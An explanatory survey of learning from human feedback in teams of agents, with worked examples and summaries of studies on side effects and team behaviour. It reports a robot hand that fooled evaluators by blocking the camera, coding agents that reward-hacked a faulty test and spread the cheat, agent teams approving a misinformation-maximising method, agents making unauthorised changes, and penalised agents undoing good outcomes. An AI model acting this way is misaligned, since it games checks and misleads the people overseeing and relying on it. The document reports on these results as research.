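# Learning from human feedback in teams of agents, and the side effects on teammates

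## Rewards, human feedback and teams of agents

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer has to specify in advance how to score success numerically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as the variant in which people define the objective and keep refining it while the system learns. It suits tasks where success is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula, such as doing a graceful backflip or giving a helpful answer.

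The method became famous through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of "post-training", the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into a usable product. Another part rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. Developers still use large amounts of RLHF on the models they train most heavily in that way, according to the book's online edition.

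Most of this work studies a single learner. But many AI systems work alongside others, including robots in a warehouse, groups of language models dividing up a project, and software assistants with human colleagues. One system's actions can help or hinder the rest, and the people judging its work may never see these effects. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will later interact.

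### States, actions and rewards

An agent is a system that observes a situation, chooses actions and can learn from the results. The situation is called the state. For a robot, the state might include where it is standing and what it is holding. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a single number for that step. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

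A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It may fix one action for each state or give every action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, and later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks them a little more with every step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 now and 5 one step later make a return of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows its policy:

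V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in state s]

A close relative, the Q-value, fixes the first action as well, so that one can compare different actions in the same state.

Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. The agent usually starts without knowing how the environment responds or what earns reward, and has to find out by trying. The return counts only rewards, so if a cleaning robot's reward has no term for scratches on the floor, two policies that differ only in the scratches they leave have the same value.

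### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for more than one agent is a Markov game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines it as a process in which all the agents act at each step, the next state depends on their combined actions, and each agent i receives its own reward Rⁱ, which may also depend on everyone's actions. The value of a state to agent i therefore depends on its own policy and on the policies of all the others. An agent that behaves exactly as before can still do worse because another agent has changed. When all the agents learn at once, the environment keeps changing for each of them.

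When there are several agents, the best policy for one usually depends on the policies of the others. Researchers therefore often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A game can have several of these equilibria, and some can be poor for the group.

In a fully cooperative game, every agent receives the same reward, R¹ = R² = … = Rᴺ, called the team reward. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this case a "team Markov game". Such a game requires more agreement than everyday teamwork does. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents who want the same prize have the same objective if they win or lose it together, but not if only one can win it. Human teammates rarely share an objective in this sense (a footballer wants the team to win and would also like to score the winning goal), but a developer can give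 several AI agents the same goal.

A team reward accounts for some effects that individual rewards leave out, because one agent's loss lowers every teammate's score. But an agent cannot tell from the shared score alone whether its own actions helped, a problem known as credit assignment.

A common goal also does not ensure that the agents' habits fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. Each rule was workable on its own, but when the two copies shared a road, they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, repeatedly leaving the emergency vehicle without a clear path. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and Hammond and colleagues expect more capable systems to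 get better at this kind of coordination.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person can't supply the reward by scoring every step, because training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second network to predict a person's judgements and used its predictions as the reward. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

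The procedure begins with recordings of the agent, which at first acts more or less at random. The training program picks pairs of clips, one to two seconds long in these experiments, and shows each pair to a person. The person chooses the better clip, marks the two as equally good, or marks them as impossible to compare, in which case the program drops the pair. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning.

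The next step is to fit the reward model, the network that predicts people's judgements. It gives a number to every step in a clip, and the sum of those numbers is the clip's score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(x preferred to y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Here x and y are the two clips. Only the difference between their scores matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability unchanged. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Chess ratings use the same idea to estimate the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their Elo points.

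Fitting means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. Suppose it gave clip x a probability of 0.88. The penalty is about 0.13 if the person chose x and about 2.1 if the person chose y. The scores therefore change most when the network gave the actual choice a low probability. Because people sometimes make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

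The policy then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores in place of a reward from the environment. As the policy's behaviour changes, people compare new clips, and the reward model trains on those comparisons too. Without them, the policy can find and exploit errors in the learned reward. Lambert describes much the same process for language models. Developers train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's preferences, and then improve the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model.

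Christiano and colleagues' agents needed only fifteen minutes to five hours of human feedback to learn most of the simulated-robot and video-game tasks they tried. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements. One evaluator gave these in less than an hour, while the policy built up about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

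In the same account, however, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the evaluators as if it were grasping. Adding thick white lines to the scene solved this problem by making depth easier to judge. The learned reward therefore depends on what the evaluators can see, and a change to the display can change what the robot learns.

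*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the score as a stand-in for whatever the evaluators were responding to in the clips they saw, without claiming that human values really are a single number. The data do not determine what the score should be beyond those clips. Researchers have extended the approach to several agents. For instance, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies the formula to each agent separately, while Mu, Luan and colleagues give every agent its own evaluator in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026).

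### Side effects, teammates and bystanders

A side effect is a consequence of an agent's behaviour that its reward does not measure. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might break, so the robot may still cause a large disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

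Side effects can be welcome, though Amodei and colleagues expect them to be harmful on average because the existing environment often reflects what people want. They treat disturbance of the environment as a proxy for their real concern, harm to the interests of others, so they see no reason to prevent a side effect that everybody likes.

Those others fall into two groups. A bystander is an agent or person whom the actions affect but whose interests are not part of the agent's reward. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, but drives fast through a puddle and soaks people on the pavement. This is optimal driving for a car that minimises travel time. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that side effects which do not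 stop the agent from finishing its task are typically hard to identify at design time.

A teammate is another agent or person who shares at least part of the agent's goal and workspace. Whether teammates fare better than pedestrians depends on the agent's reward. An agent that learns only from its own results has no more reason to avoid harming a teammate than to avoid harming a pedestrian.

Some side effects exist only when several agents act at once. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that move shelves well and do no harm when each works alone. But when several of them carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at the same time, people can no longer get through. Testing each robot alone would not reveal this problem. The robots in this example do not interfere with one another's tasks,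 but robots that need the same equipment can.

### Two robots and one tool

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that fetch tools from a shed to build things. One agent keeps a tool for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, so the others have to wait or cannot finish their work. Returning the tool would take that agent effort and benefit only the others.

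In a smaller version of that situation, which is simple enough to calculate exactly, robots A and B share one tool. The scores are invented. A higher score means a robot had a more productive shift, and a negative score means delays outweighed the value of its work. The team total is the sum of the two robots' scores.

| What happens | A's score | B's score | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A returns the tool after use | 2 | 5 | 7 |
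| A keeps the tool and B waits | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| A keeps the tool and B switches to a slower hand tool | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B has learned to take the tool first and hold it | −1 | 6 | 5 |

B scores 5 both when A is absent and when A returns the tool, so B loses nothing by sharing with a considerate colleague. Returning the tool lowers A's score from 4 to 2. If A keeps the tool, B loses 6 points by waiting or 3 by using the hand tool. The last row shows what can happen later, once B has learned to get to the tool before A. B then scores higher than in any other row, A scores much lower, and the team total is 2 points below its best.

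Suppose that people train A by comparing clips of A's work, and that their choices follow A's scores through the Bradley-Terry formula. A scores 2 points more by keeping the tool than by returning it, so they prefer keeping it with probability 0.88. They judge A's work correctly, since A does get more done that way. But A's score doesn't reflect the effect on B, because it is 4 whether B stands idle or finds another tool. The team scores more when A returns the tool, so people who compared team totals would prefer returning it, with probability 0.98 if B would otherwise wait and 0.73 if B would otherwise use the hand tool.

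## How one agent's actions change what its teammates do

When robot A keeps the shared tool, robot B loses less by switching to the hand tool than by waiting. A affects the team both by making the shared tool unavailable and by causing B to switch.

The direct effect of an action is what it changes while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. The behavioural effect is what it changes by leading other agents to act differently. A message, for example, has almost no direct effect and matters only if a teammate reads it and then acts differently.

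### Direct and behavioural effects

The size of an effect depends on the baseline, the alternative course of events against which one measures it. Here the baseline is that A returns the tool, which gives a team total of 7. Suppose A keeps the tool instead and B sticks to its plan of using it, so that B has to wait. A gains 2 points and B loses 6, a direct effect of −4 on the team. If B then switches to the hand tool, it gets 3 points back, which is the behavioural effect:

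total effect = −4 + 3 = −1

The team loses only 1 point because B makes up for most of the damage. With a teammate without a hand tool, the team would lose 4 points from the same action.

This calculation assumes that the tool is already gone when B switches. Suppose instead that A returns the tool but B uses the hand tool anyway, and still scores 2 with it. The team total is then 4, so the switch on its own lowers the total by 3 points instead of raising it by 3. Measuring each effect separately against the baseline and adding them up would give −4 − 3 = −7, while the true change is −1.

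Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, proved a formula that avoids this error. It starts with the effect of the changed behaviour alone, which is −3 here. It then subtracts the change that would result from removing the action's effect on the environment while the agents kept their new behaviour. In this example, B gets the tool back but goes on using the hand tool, and the total falls from 6 to 4, a change of −2. The formula therefore gives −3 − (−2) = −1, the correct result.

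Triantafyllou and colleagues applied the formula to a simulated hospital, where a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one run the treatment failed. They estimated that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at the tenth step and given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. About 46% of that effect came through changes in later decisions by both the clinician and the AI, and about 54% through the patient's condition. These figures rest on an extra assumption about how chance enters the model, because nobody can observe the treatment that did not happen, and several causal models can fit the same records while giving different answers.

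An earlier paper on the same idea, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), reports that an action often affects the outcome largely by changing what other agents do. An analysis that holds teammates' behaviour fixed would miss that part of the effect.

### Shared space and resources

Agents that share a resource can delay each other without communicating. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had this problem when it put many coding agents on one project. Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how the agents coordinated through a shared file, where each would claim a task and record its progress. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task at once, but agents held it for too long, never released it, or crashed while holding it. Even when the lock worked properly, twenty agents could slow down to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

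The waiting is a direct effect, like B's wait when A keeps the tool. Agents also sometimes changed the file without acquiring the lock. Cursor then dropped the lock and let every agent read the file freely, but rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust. This is a company's account of its own product, not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that developers can sometimes prevent agents from obstructing each other without retraining them.

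### Messages and examples

Agents also affect one another through information. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose studying the points at which one agent's output becomes another's input. Developers decide which agents can write to which others, what work each agent sees, which agent goes first and what each one remembers, so they can change one of these at a time and see whether the team behaves differently.

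Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, measured how a single message from one language model changes another's answers. The first model drafted an answer, and the second received the draft along with its own evidence, such as retrieved passages. The researchers tested five receiving models on five sets of questions, with and without the draft. Correct drafts helped. But among 2,667 questions that the receiver could answer correctly on its own, the draft led to a wrong answer in 297, or 11%. The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and question set. The researchers examined 82 of these reversals closely, and in 77 the receiver had adopted the sender's specific mistake.

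The obvious remedies did little. On one set of questions large enough to test this, receivers followed the message just as often when it was labeled "unverified tool output" as when it came from a teammate. Telling them to prioritize their evidence did not help, nor did having them answer before reading the message. Deleting the message helped when the sender was wrong, but lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points when the sender was right. A team therefore needs a fairly reliable way to detect bad messages before it can benefit from deleting them.

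Agreement among several teammates can be harder to resist. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) showed models a wrong answer that simulated peers supposedly endorsed. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 100% to 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the peers' answer. In some cases, a model reached the right answer in its written reasoning but gave the wrong one in its final response. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to conformity than to the bystander effect in psychology, in which people leave a problem for others to deal with.

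An agent can influence teammates who see its work, even if it sends them nothing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents could pass it only by writing code aimed at the test itself, which the instructions forbade. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

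Part of the cheating in these teams, however, came from the instructions, which said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence included, many agents cheated before they had seen any other agent do so. In a more controlled comparison, Vaid kept the set-up the same and added one accepted cheat to the record. Cheating rose from 44% to 96% in one model and from 17% to 58% in another. Claude Opus 5.5 also saw accepted cheats, but in all 84 cases it reported the faulty test instead of copying them.

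Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating after they saw it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record also cheated. One explanation is that a rejected submission still shows how to get past the test. A warning in the team chat worked better, reducing the number of cheats among 84 agents from 54 to 18. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after the warning.

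Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and put one persistently cheating agent in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, no agent in these networks cheated on a second problem, so cheating did not always carry over to new work.

Agents may learn less from seeing others follow a norm than from seeing them break it. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether language models can work out a community's norms by taking part in it. The models' beliefs improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. One model observed 173 moves that contradicted its belief about the norm and revised the belief only after its own violation. The task is very different from Vaid's, but in both cases it would be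 unwise to rely on agents to teach their teammates just by behaving well.

People who rate one agent's code may see only that it passes its tests. Even if they notice that the agent cheated and mark the code down, they can easily miss that its teammates copy the cheat later.

### Learning from one another's behaviour

The agents in the cases so far had finished training. When agents are still learning, one agent's behaviour also becomes part of another's training experience, and the effect can outlast the situation that produced it.

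*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied this in a simple video game. Two agents collect apples, each worth 1 point, and new apples grow after a delay. Either agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while, which earns no points but leaves all the apples to the shooter. Each agent learned from its own rewards and treated the other as part of the environment. After 40 million steps, agents had become aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time. They fired much less where there were plenty of apples for both.

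Language models, by contrast, start with cooperative habits from their earlier training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether those habits survive ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained pairs of models on three games in which each player can gain at the other's expense, including one where the players talk before they divide some coins. In all three, the models drifted towards greedy play and ended up with the low scores that mutual greed produces. Each model had learned to raise its own score while the other did the same, though neither had been rewarded for harming the other.

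Robot B's hoarding can arise in this way. Even if A always returns the tool, B would gain 1 point by taking it first and holding it (6 instead of 5). If A keeps the tool, B gains 4 points compared with using the hand tool, so A's habit gives B a much stronger incentive to hoard. Suppose that B waits for one shift, uses the hand tool for the next four, and has learned to get to the tool first from the sixth shift on:

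| Shifts | What B does | A's score | B's score | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 2–5 | Uses the hand tool | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 6–10 | Takes the tool first and holds it | −5 | 30 | 25 |
| All ten | | 15 | 37 | 52 |
| All ten, if A always returns the tool and B shares it | | 20 | 50 | 70 |

After five shifts, A has 10 more points than it would have had by sharing. After ten, it has 5 fewer, and the team has lost 18. Clips from the first week would show evaluators A's gain but not the later losses.

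Whether A should care depends partly on its discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count. If A keeps the tool, it gains 2 points a shift for five shifts and then loses 3 points a shift. If B never stops hoarding, keeping the tool is better for A only when 2(1 − γ⁵) is greater than 3γ⁵, which means a γ below about 0.83. An agent with γ = 0.9 would do better to share. But an ordinary learner will not discover this in time, because it responds to B's current behavior without predicting what B will learn. Some training methods try to anticipate a teammate's learning, and these are covered later with the rewards for influencing others.

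Hoarding is not inevitable, either. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) models a population of selfish learners who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. They end up never cooperating if they all learn at the same rate, but if their learning rates vary, they settle on a forgiving tit-for-tat, in which they usually return cooperation and sometimes overlook a betrayal. Their scores then come close to the best the group could achieve. Two robots in a workshop may therefore be more prone to hoarding than a large, varied team.

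### Whose job is it?

Being on a team also changes what each member treats as its own job. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané wrote about diffusion of responsibility in emergencies. A person is less likely to step in when others who could do so are present, even if nobody obstructs or dissuades them.

Cursor's agents behaved similarly after the engineers removed the lock. All had equal status, and none took responsibility for the hard problems. They made small, safe changes instead, so work went on for long periods without progress. The company then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which each complete one task without considering the wider project. According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems, and the agents then wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

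A worker that attends only to its own task may not notice when the whole project is going wrong. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of language models with single agents on twelve tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. Ten were consulting jobs based on misconduct that US federal agencies had penalised. In one, a bank wants to earn more from lending, and its data show that poorer customers are the most profitable because they pay more late fees and refinance more often. The other two tasks were to build a software system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis and one that recommends news articles.

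With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more of the consulting jobs, which raised their ethics scores, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap.

The transcripts suggest how it arose. Managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and agents working on tasks such as financial projections did not consider who the plan might harm. Agents with a broader role did raise objections, but colleagues ignored their messages and later left them off emails. Reviewers were often too deferential. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced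 method, but approved the request without mentioning the conflict.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks. On the news task, both became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

### One manager and eight coders

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, followed up these results to find out why teams behaved worse and what would fix it. They used five models from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the most capable. For the two software tasks, they compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message each other.

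In the sepsis task, the agents had 400 patient records for building a program that decides whom to treat. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues designed the task so that no program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases.

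The goal in the news task was a list of 50 articles with at most 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views in total. Neither target could be met. The 50 most-viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views combined, and the most-viewed articles were mostly misinformation. The test set contained only 45 genuine articles, so any list of 50 would be at least 10% misinformation.

These experiments therefore measure which goal the agents give up. A team may score low on safety because it prioritizes its budget, and Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard because that agent could see the whole problem. By that standard, the teams usually did worse, but the gap varied widely. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for Mythos Preview's teams than for its single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus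 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's performance in one kind of team is evidently a poor predictor of its performance in another, and greater capability does not reliably help.

The consulting tasks compared a single consultant with teams of eleven or twelve agents. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents again wrote less ethical proposals than single Opus 4.1 agents, and Opus 4.7 sometimes showed the same pattern. The gaps between teams and single agents were smaller for the other models.

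To look for diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of the software runs. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed harmful results, and whether those that noticed had tried to fix the problem, said it was somebody else's job, argued that it needed no fixing, or said nothing. It had to quote the transcript for every behaviour it recorded. Checking transcripts is better than asking agents afterwards how responsible they felt, because *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' statements about responsibility had little to do with how they had behaved towards a partner. However, Claude had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its annotations.

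Mythos Preview's teams tested the complete sepsis program less often than its single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they noticed it. Across the sepsis runs of all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher on safety than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for testing, noticing and fixing in a regression, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so these behaviours account for about 84% of the gap. On the news task, where agents in ordinary teams rarely noticed harm, the same behaviours account for only 16% of the gap, and that figure is not statistically significant.

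The researchers randomly assigned runs to a single agent or a team, so the set-up caused the gap. But they did not assign which runs would include a test or a fix, and those runs may have differed in other ways, so even the 84% is not proof of cause and effect.

They also tried many ways of improving the teams. Code review did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were dedicated agents, other coders or the manager, and even when they were instructed to check the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either, and requiring coders to report concerns to the manager didn't work reliably. A group chat helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview somewhat on the sepsis task.

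Two other changes raised the safety score more. In one, the manager made a single coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change anyone's files. In the other, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table gives the estimated gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, for the five models together.

| Set-up | Sepsis task | News task |
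|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The combination was the most reliable. On the sepsis task, it brought every model's teams up to the level of its single agents. On the news task, it brought them within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points short. It also worked best on the consulting tasks, where an independent ethics lead replaced the safety lead.

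The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead tested the whole program and fixed problems more often. The document hardly changed how often agents did either, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made each coder's own choices more cautious. The instruction to every coder gave all eight the same duty that the lead had alone, but it failed, perhaps because each coder could still easily leave the duty to somebody else.

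Developers often want a coder to stay within its assigned part, because agents that rewrite other people's files uninvited can also cause trouble. But people who rate each coder's work separately might well approve all eight parts and never learn that the finished program sends patients with sepsis home.

It is unclear how far these results extend beyond Claude. Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap in the two OpenAI models they tested, but neither was a good test. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, which left little room for a team to do worse, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send their emails in the right format.

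## Why effects on teammates are harder to specify than direct effects

A designer who wants a robot to spare a vase can penalize the robot for breaking it. The vase either breaks or stays whole, and the penalty can stay fixed. A fixed penalty works less well for robot A's effects on robot B, because those effects depend on how B responds, and B's responses may change over time.

### The same action with a different teammate

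Suppose the designer penalizes A for keeping the shared tool. When A keeps it, the team loses 4 points if B waits, 1 if B switches to the hand tool, and none if B has no use for the shared tool that day. In the last case, any penalty above 2 points would make A give up 2 points of its own work for no benefit.

Retraining B can even reverse which of A's actions is better for the team. Suppose the retrained B holds on to any tool it gets. If A leaves the shared tool on the rack at the start of a shift, B takes it for the whole shift and the team scores 5. If A keeps it and B uses the hand tool, the team scores 6. A penalty that the designer set for keeping the tool, when B still shared, would now push A towards the lower score.

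Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, found a similar spread in a simulated kitchen. A robot took dishes from one cupboard and utensils from another, cooked a meal, and then put everything in the utensil cupboard because that was faster. A person who had not seen this came in next. If the person wanted the utensils, the robot's shortcut did no harm, because the utensils were in their usual place. If the person wanted the dishes, they lost 7 points to extra steps. A person who wanted the dishes but never checked a second cupboard could not finish.

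The robot could prevent the harm in all three cases by putting everything back where it had found it, but doing so lost it 4 points. This is a sensible precaution when the robot doesn't know what the next person wants, but it relies on people expecting the old arrangement.

### Losses that appear later, in another agent's record

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ran an experiment in which two agents needed the same key to enter a factory and build a box. When the first agent optimized only its own reward, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second agent could not finish and scored −123. When the first agent gave some weight to the other's reward, it returned the key, and the scores were −25 and −33. Leaving with the key therefore raised the first agent's score by 1 point and lowered the second agent's by 90. Anyone judging the first agent's record alone would prefer the run in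 which it left with the key.

The people affected may not be part of the work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, a user asks the agent to move a meeting, and the agent makes a mistake if it also sends unrequested invitations to outside partners. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal.

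The second figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting and the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. On the clear requests alone, the figure was 4.1%. Unauthorised changes are also not always harmful. Still, task success was a poor guide to how often agents made them. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of its runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

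Helping one colleague can harm another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another, and 43.9% of what the paper calls "trap" favours harmed an absent team. Feedback from whoever asked for the favour could easily leave out this harm.

Delay is a problem even when the reward includes the teammate's losses. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 6 points that comes eleven steps later counts as only 1.9, which is less than the 2 points A gains immediately by keeping the tool. A would also have to learn that its own choice caused the loss, even though many other things happened in between. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that people's feedback can arrive late too.

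### Harm compared with what?

If the baseline is that A returns the tool, then keeping it lowers B's score from 5 to 2, a harm of 3. But if everyone in this workshop keeps the tools they pick up, B would expect to score 2, so A does no harm by keeping the tool and helps B by 3 by returning it. The robots' actions and scores are the same in both cases, but a penalty equal to the harm would make A return the tool under the first baseline and have no effect under the second.

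Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to stop a single agent from causing side effects. Amodei and colleagues considered a penalty for changing the environment, which would save designers from having to list every vase. They saw that an agent with such a penalty might resist all change, including changes made by other agents. The usual form of the idea is

training reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

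where β sets how much the penalty counts.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in tiny simulated worlds. In one, a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry person. The agent only had to reach a certain square, and it could get there just as quickly without touching the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three penalties tested led the agent to take the dish off the belt. Once the person had eaten the sushi, the world could never return to its starting state, so the agent avoided a penalty by stopping the meal.

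Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in a second world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

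The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and did not put the vase back. But comparing outcomes after one step misses delayed harm, because a vase that the agent puts on the belt is still whole a moment later. The program therefore has to simulate the future with and without the action, usually assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards.

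*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a problem with that assumption. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping may let in a wind that knocks over a vase. It should close the door behind it, but it has already been penalized for the vase breaking in the simulation, and closing the door doesn't remove that penalty. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect.

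A neutral baseline is even harder to find in a team. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly stopping is hardly passive if a robot is carrying a heavy box. Stopping is even less passive if a teammate is holding the other end. Simulating the future also requires predicting what the teammate will do.

### Why measures of an agent's own options miss harm to others

A penalty also needs a way to measure the deviation from its baseline. An early method measured only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. It gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone.

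Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, it compares how easily the agent could reach that state from the baseline with how easily it can reach it now, then averages the losses. The simplest version ignores how long it takes to reach a state. Under that version, if the agent could have reached all ten possible states and an action puts two permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.2. Pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, therefore gets a larger penalty than pushing it along a wall.

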